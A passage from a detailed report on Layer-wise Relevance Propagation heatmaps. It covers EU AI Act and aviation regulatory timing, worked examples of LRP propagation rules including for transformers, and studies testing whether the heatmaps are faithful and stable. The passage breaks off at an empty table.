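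Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Legislators mainly wanted to give standards bodies and national authorities more time to prepare. The missing standards could matter for heatmaps because they may specify what a provider must do to make an output interpretable.

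Under the same regulation, if a manufacturer has lawfully sold a type of device before the relevant date, the new duties apply to that type only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The European Commission can also limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to medical devices where existing product law protects people at least as well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify such cases.

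It is less clear whether people can already use the right to an explanation in Article 86. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but it postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the right depends on that classification. Someone who asked for an explanation today might be told that no system yet counts as high-risk for this purpose.

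### Aviation, international standards and the FDA

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to aircraft, even after 2028. Instead, EU authorities must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules. A similar arrangement applies to the EU's approval rules for cars and, under the Omnibus, to machinery. Sector rules will therefore govern two of the most common examples in arguments for LRP: a network that detects pedestrians and one that locates a runway.

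In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as its response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for this work, the rules will build on the agency's 2024 guidance for machine learning. EASA published a proposed new issue of that guidance in June 2026.

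EASA (2026) summarised its approach in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It said that users, organisations and authorities should have the information they need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, and that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". In the paper, EASA asks for explainability but names no technique. Its standard resembles Ward and Habli's context branch. For example, the same heatmap of a runway might suit an accident investigator but not a pilot on final approach.

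EASA also classifies AI systems by their level of human involvement. At the lower levels, a system assists people or acts under their oversight. At the highest level, it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time, so there may be nobody to read a heatmap in time to change the outcome. Explanations would then serve mainly developers and investigators. For systems that people oversee, the agency warns that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it tells authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

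The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254. A summary of ISO/IEC (2025) describes it as practical for developers who build interpretable models or add post-hoc explanations, and for auditors who assess whether explanations are sufficient. It also covers how to evaluate explanations and how they fit into verification and validation. The specification offers guidance, and manufacturers have no legal duty to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. In 2024, ISO and IEC also published TR 5469 on AI in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. TR 5469 is a technical report, a type of document that contains no requirements.

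In 2022, Jia and colleagues reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed to oversee AI-based medical software throughout its life, including after release, and that an FDA workshop had treated explainability as one component of transparency. They derived three objectives from the FDA's proposal and the work of an international group of medical device regulators: good performance, correctly built software and clinical validation.

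Clinical validation includes evidence that the software's output is associated with the condition it is meant to detect or predict. Jia and colleagues add their own argument that explanation methods can help supply this evidence. Their account does not suggest that the FDA required LRP or any other explanation method, and they complain that the guidance available at the time set sensible objectives but gave too little detail on how to meet them.

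## How LRP computes relevance, and what a relevance score means

How much an LRP heatmap depends on the propagation rule is easiest to see in a network small enough to work through by hand.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so the obvious share of the output to credit to an input is its own product. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applied LRP to the way people walk, presents the method as a generalisation of this idea to non-linear models. LRP works one layer at a time, and someone has to choose how to divide the credit at each layer.

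### A network with two inputs

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and adds no constants to its sums. The hidden units use ReLU, the function that replaces negative sums with zero. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the forward pass gives:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1
- output = h₁ + 2h₂ = 5

The software stores these values and then works backwards. The output starts with relevance equal to its own score, 5. Write zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ for what unit i contributes to the sum in unit j, and zⱼ for the whole sum. Under LRP's basic rule, unit i receives the fraction zᵢⱼ/zⱼ of unit j's relevance. A unit that feeds several others adds up what it receives from each:

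Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

The output is the sum of 3 from h₁ and 2 from h₂, so those are their relevances. In h₁, x₁ contributed 1 and x₂ contributed 2, so they receive 1 and 2. In h₂, x₁ contributed 2 and x₂ contributed −1, which sum to 1. The relevance of h₂ is twice that sum, so x₁ and x₂ receive twice their contributions, 4 and −2. In total, x₁ has a relevance of 5 and x₂ has 0.

The relevances in each layer add up to 5. This property, called conservation, lets a reader interpret a score as a part of the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares it to Kirchhoff's laws, by which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. Conservation is a weak constraint, though, because a rule that gave all 5 to x₂ would also satisfy it.

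The zero for x₂ is also easy to misread. The input x₂ feeds into both hidden units, raising the output by 2 through h₁ and lowering it by 2 through h₂, so its effects cancel out. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes an input with no relevance as "rather uninvolved", which doesn't fit x₂. A pale pixel in a heatmap may therefore have had either no effect on the output or opposing effects that cancelled out.

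### Other ways to divide the score

The positive-only rule ignores contributions that lower a unit's sum and divides the unit's relevance among the rest. This changes nothing for h₁, but h₂ now gives all of its relevance, 2, to x₁. The totals become 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so x₂ has two fifths of the relevance, although it had none under the basic rule. If the output score is positive, no input can receive negative relevance, so the heatmap cannot show evidence against the class.

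The alpha-beta rule keeps both kinds of contribution but handles them separately. It divides α times the unit's relevance among the inputs that raised its sum, and takes β times the relevance away from those that lowered it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) Rⱼ

Here z⁺ is the size of a positive contribution and z⁻ is the size of a negative one. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule. Users choose α and β so that α − β = 1, which preserves the total relevance as long as a unit has contributions of both kinds. In the example, h₁ has only positive contributions, so applying the formula literally with α = 2 and β = 1 would pass down 6 from h₁, even though it received only 3.

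The gamma rule adds γ times each positive weight to that weight before dividing, so positive contributions count for more but negative ones are still included. With γ = 1, x₁ gets about 3.67 and x₂ about 1.33. Setting γ to zero gives the basic rule, and a very large γ approaches the positive-only rule.

The epsilon rule adds a number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

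This avoids division by zero and reduces the relevance that passes through weakly activated units. If ε = 1 in the lower layer only, h₁ passes on three quarters of its relevance and h₂ only half. The inputs receive 2.75 and 0.5, and the remaining 1.75 disappears.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Positive-only | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 in the lower layer | 2.75 | 0.5 | 3.25 |

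All four rules rank x₁ above x₂, but another rule would not. Lee and Millan Arias apply LRP to single arithmetic operations instead of whole layers, and they divide an addition's relevance in proportion to the absolute size of its terms. If a network computed h₂ by adding 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂ in a separate step, this rule would give x₁ two thirds of h₂'s relevance and x₂ one third, even though x₂ lowered the sum. The totals would be 2.33 for x₁ and 2.67 for x₂, which still add up to 5 but rank x₂ higher.

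Most real networks add a constant, called a bias, to each sum, and the bias can take a share of the relevance. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) counts this share as conserved because Bach and colleagues had treated biases as extra units. This accounting is consistent, but the biases' share never reaches the pixels. The relevance values in a heatmap can therefore add up to less than the score, even when a paper describes its method as conserving relevance.

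### Why practitioners mix rules

For a ReLU network without biases, applying the basic rule at every layer gives the same result as multiplying each input by the gradient of the output. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. In the example, the gradient is 5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and multiplying by the inputs gives 5 and 0 again. But gradients in deep networks are erratic. Samek and colleagues show this with consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, where the gradient changes much faster than the network's score for "barbell". The basic rule carries this noise into the heatmap.

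Practitioners therefore use different rules at different depths. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) describes a common arrangement that uses the basic rule in the layers near the output and the epsilon rule in the middle. Samek and colleagues recommend the gamma rule for the lower layers, where it is more robust because it gives more weight to positive contributions. For tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the network's classification layer and the alpha-beta rule in the layers below.

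The layer next to the pixels often gets its own rule. One option is a flat rule, which *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) tried on networks for geoscience. It spreads a unit's relevance evenly over all the inputs connected to it, whatever their values, and so deliberately gives up some detail. Another option uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, so that even a black pixel, whose value is zero, can receive relevance.

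To choose among the many combinations, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, suggest starting with the positive-only rule in the hidden layers. They advise switching to α = 2 and β = 1 if the heatmaps are too diffuse or the user needs negative relevance. If the results are still unsatisfactory, they recommend trying more rules and selecting among them with a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how fast the output falls. The best choice differed between two image networks, with α = 2 and β = 1 working well on CaffeNet and the positive-only rule being more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

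This advice is sensible for researchers but awkward for an assurance case. "Too diffuse" is partly a judgement about how the heatmap looks, and an engineer who keeps changing the rule until the heatmap looks right may be selecting for plausibility. Selecting the rule with a removal test is better, though it ties the heatmap to that test. *EVO-LRP* (2025) automates the search with an evolutionary algorithm and optimises separately for faithfulness, sensitivity and sparseness, producing a different relevance map for each. It then combines the maps, subtracts the relevance common to all classes and clips the most extreme 1% of scores at each end. The result is sharper than standard LRP, but it would be hard to explain to an ophthalmologist what its colours measure.

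Montavon and colleagues also recommend applying LRP to types of network on which it has already worked and, if necessary, training a new one with few fully connected layers and with biases that are zero or negative. A manufacturer could follow this advice when designing a device, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants heatmaps for a network it has already bought.

Some LRP rules have a firmer mathematical basis than others. The positive-only rule follows from deep Taylor decomposition, which approximates each unit by a linear function around a reference point where its relevance would be zero. The general alpha-beta rule had no such basis until *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derived it from a game in which two players trace routes from the output back to the inputs. In this game, an input's relevance is the output multiplied by the difference between the weights of the positive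 and negative routes that reach it. The derivation shows that the alpha-beta rule is mathematically coherent, but it gives no reason to prefer α = 2 to α = 1 for a tissue classifier.

### LRP for transformers

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in a text and small patches in a picture. In its attention layers, each token collects information from the others. The network computes a query vector from one token and compares it with key vectors computed from all the tokens. The softmax function turns the results into positive attention weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to average other vectors, called values.

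An attention layer computes its weights from the input, whereas an ordinary layer uses the same weights for every input. A word can therefore affect an attention layer's output both through its value and by changing how much attention other words receive. The basic LRP rule has no way to divide relevance between an attention weight and the value it multiplies.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) made an early adaptation, but it used LRP to rank the parts of the attention layers and stopped before reaching the words. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, carried relevance back to the input and found that attention was only one of two obstacles. The other was layer normalisation, a step that subtracts the average from a set of activations and divides by their spread. Doubling all the activations leaves the result almost unchanged, so multiplying inputs by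 gradients gives shares that nearly cancel. The fraction of relevance that survives is

1 − Var / (ε + Var)

where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is a tiny constant in the normalisation step. With a variance of 1 and ε at one millionth, a typical setting, about one millionth of the relevance gets through.

Ali and colleagues solved both problems by treating the attention weights and the normalising factor as fixed numbers while computing the explanation. This makes each step linear, so the basic rule applies. The method takes only small changes to the code, but the heatmap shows which tokens supplied the information, not why the network attended to them. A word that mattered only because it directed attention to other words gets no relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* adds that the early implementation applied LRP rules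 only inside the attention blocks, leaving out the ordinary layers between them.

Achtibat and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, pass relevance through the attention weights as well. When the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, their method, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance to each. For softmax, with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, they use

Rᵢ = xᵢ (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

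where R′ is the relevance that arrives from above. Some relevance disappears in this step. Achtibat and colleagues accept the loss because softmax produces equal, non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, as if it contained a hidden bias.

AttnLRP did better than the fixed-attention method in its developers' tests, but on an image transformer the choice of rule for the ordinary layers made a much bigger difference. Replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule raised the fixed-attention method's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP with the gamma rule scored 6.19. The developers saw no noise in language models comparable to that in the image transformer, and kept the epsilon rule for language models.

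Splitting a product's relevance in half between its two factors makes the explanation depend on where a programmer put the brackets, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows. Suppose a model multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12 and the other two numbers receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 and the others receive 6 each. The function and the output are the same in both cases, and setting any one of the three numbers to zero would reduce the output by the full 24.

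You et al. found the same effect in two small attention networks that had identical weights but multiplied their matrices in a different order. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. The networks had no softmax, which prevents this kind of reordering in a normal transformer, so the result doesn't show how much the problem affects ordinary transformers. It still matters for an assurance case, because a software update that leaves every output unchanged could in principle change the heatmaps.

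*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out another gap in earlier rules, which passed no relevance to information about the order of tokens. A transformer needs this positional information to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The paper treats each input as a token together with its position and gives both a share of the relevance. It proves that its rules conserve relevance in models that encode position within the attention layers, but the final step adds up only the positive shares, so the scores a user sees need not sum to the output.

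There is still no settled way to apply LRP to attention. *Playing the Network Backward*, published two years after AttnLRP, goes back to holding the attention weights fixed. So does *RelP* (2025), which uses LRP to find the internal components responsible for a language model's behaviour. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) instead propagates relevance through softmax, and uses the scores while the model is running to reduce false statements about images. A reader who knows only that someone used LRP on a transformer therefore knows little about what the scores mean.

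### What a score means

A relevance score is the share of one output that LRP assigns to an input feature, for one input case and under a chosen rule. The meaning of a heatmap therefore depends on which output, case and rule were used.

A heatmap's meaning can change with which output quantity LRP divides up. Samek and colleagues explain a network's output for "passenger car" on a picture that also contains a locomotive. When they divide up the raw score, both vehicles have positive relevance. When they divide up a quantity based on the probability of "passenger car" relative to all other classes, the locomotive has negative relevance, shown in blue, because it makes a competing class more likely. Both heatmaps are reasonable, but a reader who doesn't know which quantity the software used could draw the wrong conclusion about the locomotive.

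A relevance score is a feature's share of the output, which people can mistake for the drop in output when the feature is removed. In the two-input network, setting x₂ to zero leaves the output at 5, because h₁ falls from 3 to 1 while h₂ rises from 1 to 2. Setting x₁ to zero reduces the output to 2, a drop of 3, because h₂'s sum becomes negative and ReLU sets it to zero. The basic rule gives x₁ a score of 5 and x₂ a score of 0, and the positive-only rule gives them 3 and 2, so each rule matches only one of the drops. No conserving rule could match both, because the drops add up to 3 and the shares have to add up to 5. Neither rule is wrong, but because a share and a drop are different quantities, a heatmap can't replace the test of painting out the rails.

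Gradient maps and occlusion maps, the main alternatives to LRP, measure the effects of changes more directly. A gradient map shows the gradients, here 5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Montavon and colleagues explain that, for a picture of a car, a gradient map shows what would make the picture more or less like a car to the network, while LRP shows what makes it a car. An occlusion map covers one part of the input at a time and records the drop in the output. If covering an input means setting it to zero, the scores here are 3 and 0. These scores have a clear meaning, but they depend on what replaces the covered part. They can also miss features that substitute for each other, since covering either one alone changes nothing. Occlusion is slow because the network has to run again for every covered patch. In Samek and colleagues' comparison on the image network VGG-16, occlusion produced 2.4 explanations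 per second and showed only rough regions, while LRP produced 204 per second and kept fine detail.

None of these scores describes the effect of larger changes to an input. The basic rule, the gradient and occlusion all give x₂ a score of zero, yet raising x₂ from 2 to 6 would turn off h₂ and increase the output to 7. A safety engineer who concluded from these zeros that x₂ was harmless would be wrong for some inputs the network might well receive.

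The example also shows why an ordinary LRP heatmap can't separate the colour of the rails from their shape. Input x₁ contributes through both h₁ and h₂, and its score of 5 is the sum of the two contributions. If h₁ responded to colour and h₂ to shape, the heatmap would show only the total. The backward pass computes the two contributions separately, and Montavon and colleagues note that users can keep only the relevance that flows through a particular unit. Concept relevance propagation builds on this idea.

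Relevance scores are even harder to interpret when the output depends on a missing feature. Montavon and colleagues describe a relevant feature as one that is present in the input and to which the model reacts. Under the basic, positive-only, gamma and epsilon rules, an input of zero contributes nothing to any sum, so it receives no relevance. If x₂ is zero, the output is still 5, and x₁ receives all of it. Part of that score depends on the absence of x₂, which would otherwise have lowered h₂. Similarly, a network might label a chest X-ray "healthy" largely because it found no lesion. A heatmap can colour the healthy tissue, but it can't show that the absence of a lesion contributed to the label.

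## Whether LRP heatmaps are faithful and stable

Premises 2 and 3 of the argument for LRP, faithfulness and stability, are about the heatmap itself rather than its readers. Researchers have tested LRP for both since 2015, and their results depend a good deal on which propagation rule they use.

### A hospital tag and a heatmap of the lung

Suppose two hospitals supply chest X-rays to train a pneumonia detector. One of them treats much sicker patients and places a small metal tag in the corner of every image, so the network learns to respond to the tag. A radiologist opens one of that hospital's X-rays and sees the output "pneumonia" and a heatmap with a red patch over the lower left lung. Pneumonia often appears there, so the radiologist accepts the output. The heatmap is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful heatmap would have marked the tag, and the radiologist would have thought that absurd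 and might have found the fault.

Researchers can test whether the heatmap is faithful by covering the tag and checking whether the score drops, then uncovering it and doing the same with the patch of lung. Showing the heatmap to more radiologists would not test this, because they would probably approve of it too. The experiment can establish what Innani and colleagues call "causal validity", which means that changing the marked region changes the output. Radiologists can establish "causability", which means that the explanation gives an expert a clinically meaningful understanding. Innani and colleagues note that a model can satisfy one without the other.

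Without an experiment to check it, people can justify almost any heatmap after seeing it. *Generalization on the Enhancement of Layerwise Relevance Interpretability of Deep Neural Network* (Tjoa and Guan, 2020) discusses a heatmap that marks the area around the middle prong of a handwritten 3. This looks sensible, but if other 3s get quite different heatmaps, the explanation suffers from what the paper calls "hindsight justification". Tjoa and Guan want researchers to agree beforehand on what a correct heatmap looks like. That would make the judgements less arbitrary, but the agreed heatmap would show a good way to recognise a 3, which may not be how a particular network does it.

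*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more strictly, relative to a set of input changes and a tolerance. An explanation is faithful only if its scores predict, within the tolerance, how the output responds to those changes, and if the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. For the pneumonia detector, the changes might be covering small areas with grey. A heatmap that predicted the effects of grey patches could still fail to predict the effect of brightening the image. LRP also has difficulty meeting this definition because a relevance score is a share of the output, which need not equal the drop in output when a feature is removed. Most tests of LRP therefore check only whether the heatmap ranks the regions in the right order.

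### Removing the highest-scoring regions

The usual test of that order is region perturbation, which comes from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015). It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for the class that the network predicted, and rank small squares of the image by their scores.
2. Replace the pixels in the top square with random colours, run the network again and record its output.
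3. Do the same with the next square, leaving the earlier ones scrambled, and continue for a fixed number of squares.
4. Average the drops from the original output over all steps and images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))⟩

Here f is the network's score, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, the sum runs from k = 0 to L, and the angle brackets denote the average over images. Suppose the score starts at 10, falls to 6 after the first replacement and to 3 after the second. The drops from the starting score are 0, 4 and 7, so the AOPC is about 3.7. If another heatmap ranks the same two squares in the opposite order and the score goes from 10 to 9 to 3, the AOPC is about 2.7. The AOPC is higher when the heatmap ranks the most important square first.

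Samek's group, which included several of LRP's developers, used 5,040 images from each of three collections: SUN397, MIT Places and ILSVRC2012 (part of ImageNet). They replaced the 100 top-ranked squares of 9 × 9 pixels, or 15.7% of each image, with random colours, and repeated this ten times to even out the randomness. They compared LRP with sensitivity maps (which show the size of the gradient), deconvolution maps (from an older backward method) and a random order.

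LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule at α = 2 and β = 1. On SUN397, sensitivity maps did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues also found that LRP heatmaps compressed into smaller files, which they took as a sign that the heatmaps were less noisy. On SUN397, the files averaged 154 kilobytes for LRP, 166 for deconvolution and 183 for sensitivity maps. But file size is a poor measure of faithfulness, because a blank heatmap would have the smallest file.

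This result was useful in 2015, when people mostly judged heatmaps by eye, but it is weaker evidence now. LRP outperformed only two other methods, and the researchers acknowledge that one of them measures something slightly different. The test also depends only on the ranking, so a heatmap could pass even if its relevance shares were entirely the wrong size.

### Scrambled pixels and unnatural images

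The network has never trained on images with squares of random colours, so scrambling a square may lower the network's score even if that square contained nothing important. In a photograph of a retina, a scrambled square might resemble a lesion and raise the score for disease.

The 2015 experiment gives some reason to worry about this. Samek's group tested a network on SUN397 that had been trained on MIT Places, and they attributed the sensitivity maps' poor result to the mismatch. If ordinary photographs from another collection can distort a comparison, scrambled ones might too. The test scrambles the same number of squares for every method, so the unfamiliarity of scrambled images alone should not favour any of them much. But a heatmap whose top squares are side by side produces one large scrambled patch, while a scattered heatmap produces many small ones, and a network may react to them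 differently.

One remedy researchers have tried is to make milder changes, such as replacing each patch with a blurred copy of itself. For tissue images, Innani and colleagues recommend blurring, filling the gap from neighbouring tissue, or varying the colours as different stains would. They warn against solid blocks of colour. Milder changes look more natural, but different changes can give different results, and there is no single right choice.

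Another remedy, ROAR, removes the top-ranked pixels from the images and trains a new network on the remaining pixels. If the new network is still accurate, the removed pixels weren't needed. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, point out that two very different heatmap methods both did worse than a random ranking on this test, so it doesn't separate the methods they wanted to compare. ROAR also tests a new network rather than the one in the clinic, and the new network may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored. A developer could instead train the network on partly masked images from the start. This would satisfy the 2026 definition but would not help a hospital that has already bought its network.

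### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer comparisons include stronger competing methods. *Playing the Network Backward* tuned each adjustable method on 50 images and tested it on 565 others. Some of its authors work at Fraunhofer HHI, as do several of LRP's developers. The table shows some of its results for ViT-B/16, an image transformer. The adjustable methods used the settings that best located the object, except for the alpha-beta rule, whose settings were fixed.

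| Method | Network's score over the first 20% of pixel removals (lower is better) | Share of relevance on the object (higher is better) | Largest change in the heatmap after small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.43 | 0.644 | 0.456 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 6.64 | 0.644 | 0.300 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule, α = 2 | 6.97 | 0.509 | 0.166 |
| New variant, tuned to mark the object | 7.48 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
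| KernelSHAP | 7.50 | 0.565 | 0.897 |
| Gradient | 8.08 | 0.411 | 1.290 |

The LRP rules did best at finding pixels that the network depended on. The new variant did clearly worse on pixel removal, but its heatmaps fitted the objects most closely, so someone choosing by eye would probably have preferred the less faithful heatmaps. The best rule on the removal test also depended on the network, with the epsilon rule leading on the image network VGG-16 and the gamma rule on ResNet-50.

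Studies outside photography also favour LRP, with caveats. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports that LRP was the most faithful method on all three models of gene activity it tested. However, the researchers also used this faithfulness test to choose LRP's rules for each model, which gives LRP an advantage over any method not tuned similarly.

*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) adapted Samek's test to a transformer that reads recordings of brain activity. Removing channels in the order given by each recording's own LRP scores produced an average AOPC of 0.804, about 15.5 times the figure for a random order. The standard deviation across recordings was 0.860, larger than the average, so the heatmaps evidently worked much better for some recordings than for others. A good average therefore doesn't show whether the single heatmap a clinician is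 looking at is faithful. When the researchers averaged the heatmaps and applied a single order to every recording, the AOPC fell to 0.393. Developers who combine heatmaps to describe a model as a whole may therefore make them much less faithful.

### Agreement with marked retinal lesions

Doctors often judge a medical heatmap by whether it marks the disease. In *To pretrain or not?*, Srinivasan, Strodthoff and colleagues (2022) measured how well LRP heatmaps do this. The team, which included several of LRP's developers, trained networks of the same design in four ways to grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. They then computed LRP heatmaps with the positive-only rule for 80 photographs on which experts had outlined three types of lesion: hard exudates (bright yellowish deposits), haemorrhages and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels).

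The table gives the average share of positive relevance inside the outlines for two of the four networks, and for random noise used in place of a heatmap.

| Source of the heatmap | Hard exudates | Haemorrhages | Microaneurysms | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 4.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Network that trained only on labelled retinas | 19.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 22.7% |
| Network that first learned from unlabelled everyday photographs | 7.3% | 7.7% | 2.0% | 16.7% |

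Both networks' heatmaps overlapped with the lesions more than noise did. Srinivasan and colleagues concluded that the first network relied too heavily on hard exudates and may have ignored the smaller lesions. The second network was the most accurate of the four, but its heatmaps agreed less with the experts overall than the first network's did, so a hospital that chose between the two by overall agreement would have picked the less accurate one.

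Even for the first network, more than three quarters of the positive relevance lay outside the outlines. Some of it may have fallen on soft exudates, lesions that the researchers left out because the experts had outlined them in only some of the photographs. The rest could mean that the network used healthy tissue or that the heatmap was wrong, and measuring the overlap can't show which.

The study's other measure, how much of the lesion area falls among the highest-scoring pixels, is harder to interpret. Random noise scored about 99% on it, while no network's heatmaps averaged more than 74%, so it does not support the claim that the heatmaps beat chance.

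Noise is also a weak control. Hard exudates are bright and have sharp edges, so a program that only traced edges might overlap with them well. Edge-tracing can't fully explain the results, because it would give the same result for every network, and these networks differed by a factor of almost three on hard exudates. Still, the heatmaps could depend mostly on a network's lower layers, which detect edges and colours, and very little on the upper layers that turn them into a diagnosis. Blurring the exudates and rerunning the network would have shown more directly whether it used them.

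### The dispute over randomised networks

Sixt and colleagues argued that many heatmaps, including those from the positive-only rule, depend little on the network's upper layers. They used a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. A researcher replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers and recomputes the heatmap, then randomises the layer below as well, and so on down to the first. This makes the network's outputs meaningless, so a heatmap that explains them should change.

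On 200 ImageNet photographs, the heatmaps from the positive-only rule hardly changed, even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues also explained an intact VGG-16 network's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph, and the two heatmaps were almost identical.

They proved why this happens. Under the positive-only rule, every unit passes down only non-negative shares, and repeating this over many layers mixes the relevance until its starting point hardly matters. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. The relevance for "cat" starts entirely on the left unit and the relevance for "spaniel" entirely on the right. One layer down, the left and right units hold 60% and 40% of the relevance for "cat", and 40% and 60% for "spaniel". After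 two layers the figures are 52% and 48%, or the reverse, and after three they are 50.4% and 49.6%. The product of the layers' matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layer, which decides between cat and spaniel, can then only scale the whole heatmap up or down, and software usually removes that difference by rescaling heatmaps before showing them.

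Negative shares sometimes prevent this mixing. With α = 2 and β = 1, mixing was measured on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With α = 5 and β = 4, it was considerable on ResNet-50 and weaker on VGG-16. It did not occur with the basic rule, because that rule amounts to multiplying the input by the gradient, or with DeepLIFT, the method used for the ventilator scores. Using the basic rule near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the layers below helped on VGG-16, where randomising the upper layers changed how strong the colours were in each area but not the finer details. This combination did not solve the problem on ResNet-50.

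LRP's developers replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, several versions of LRP did much better than gradient methods in a test that blurred the top-ranked patches, but worse on the randomisation test. The developers blamed the randomisation test for this conflict, for two main reasons.

The first problem with the randomisation test is that noisy heatmaps pass it easily. The test measures how similar the heatmaps are before and after randomisation, and two heatmaps of pure noise are very dissimilar. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so their good results on the test may have little to do with faithfulness.

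The second is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, the lake stays irrelevant however the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if one group of units is at least five times as active as another of the same size, the less active group has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more to a unit with random weights.

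The clearest case involves skip connections, which copy a layer's activations past the next few layers and add them back in. Randomising one late layer of ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP heatmap correctly showed little change as well.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. Binder and colleagues still accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check, agree that changing a network's weights should change its explanations, and concede that perturbation tests are imperfect. But their reply doesn't justify the positive-only rule, because the cat and spaniel comparison involved no randomisation. Good results in patch-blurring tests don't justify it either, because most ImageNet photographs show a single kind of object, and a heatmap that marks that object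 for every class will do well in those tests.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), an outside group, proposed an explanation that accounts for both sides' findings. They studied the positive-only rule and similar methods that discard negative contributions, and proved that in a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough units, such a heatmap resembles the input image. This would explain why the heatmaps have clear outlines, why those outlines survive randomisation, and why removing the marked pixels still lowers the network's performance. Zheng and colleagues see the heatmap as a picture of the information the network used rather than a score for each pixel. Under either interpretation, a crisp outline of a tumour is not evidence that the network has learned anything about tumours, since an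 untrained network could produce one too.

The latest results from Fraunhofer HHI still show that LRP heatmaps can remain correlated with the originals after the network is randomised. In *Playing the Network Backward*, heatmaps from the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 on the transformer had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after the whole network was randomised. No other method in the comparison had a higher correlation. The epsilon rule's was 0.341 on VGG-16, possibly because LRP multiplies by the input and so leaves a trace of the picture. The paper proposes comparing the routes that relevance takes through the network, which do change sharply. But a radiologist sees only the map, and the paper accepts that "the map-level failure stands".

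| Rule | What the experiments and proofs found |
|---|---|
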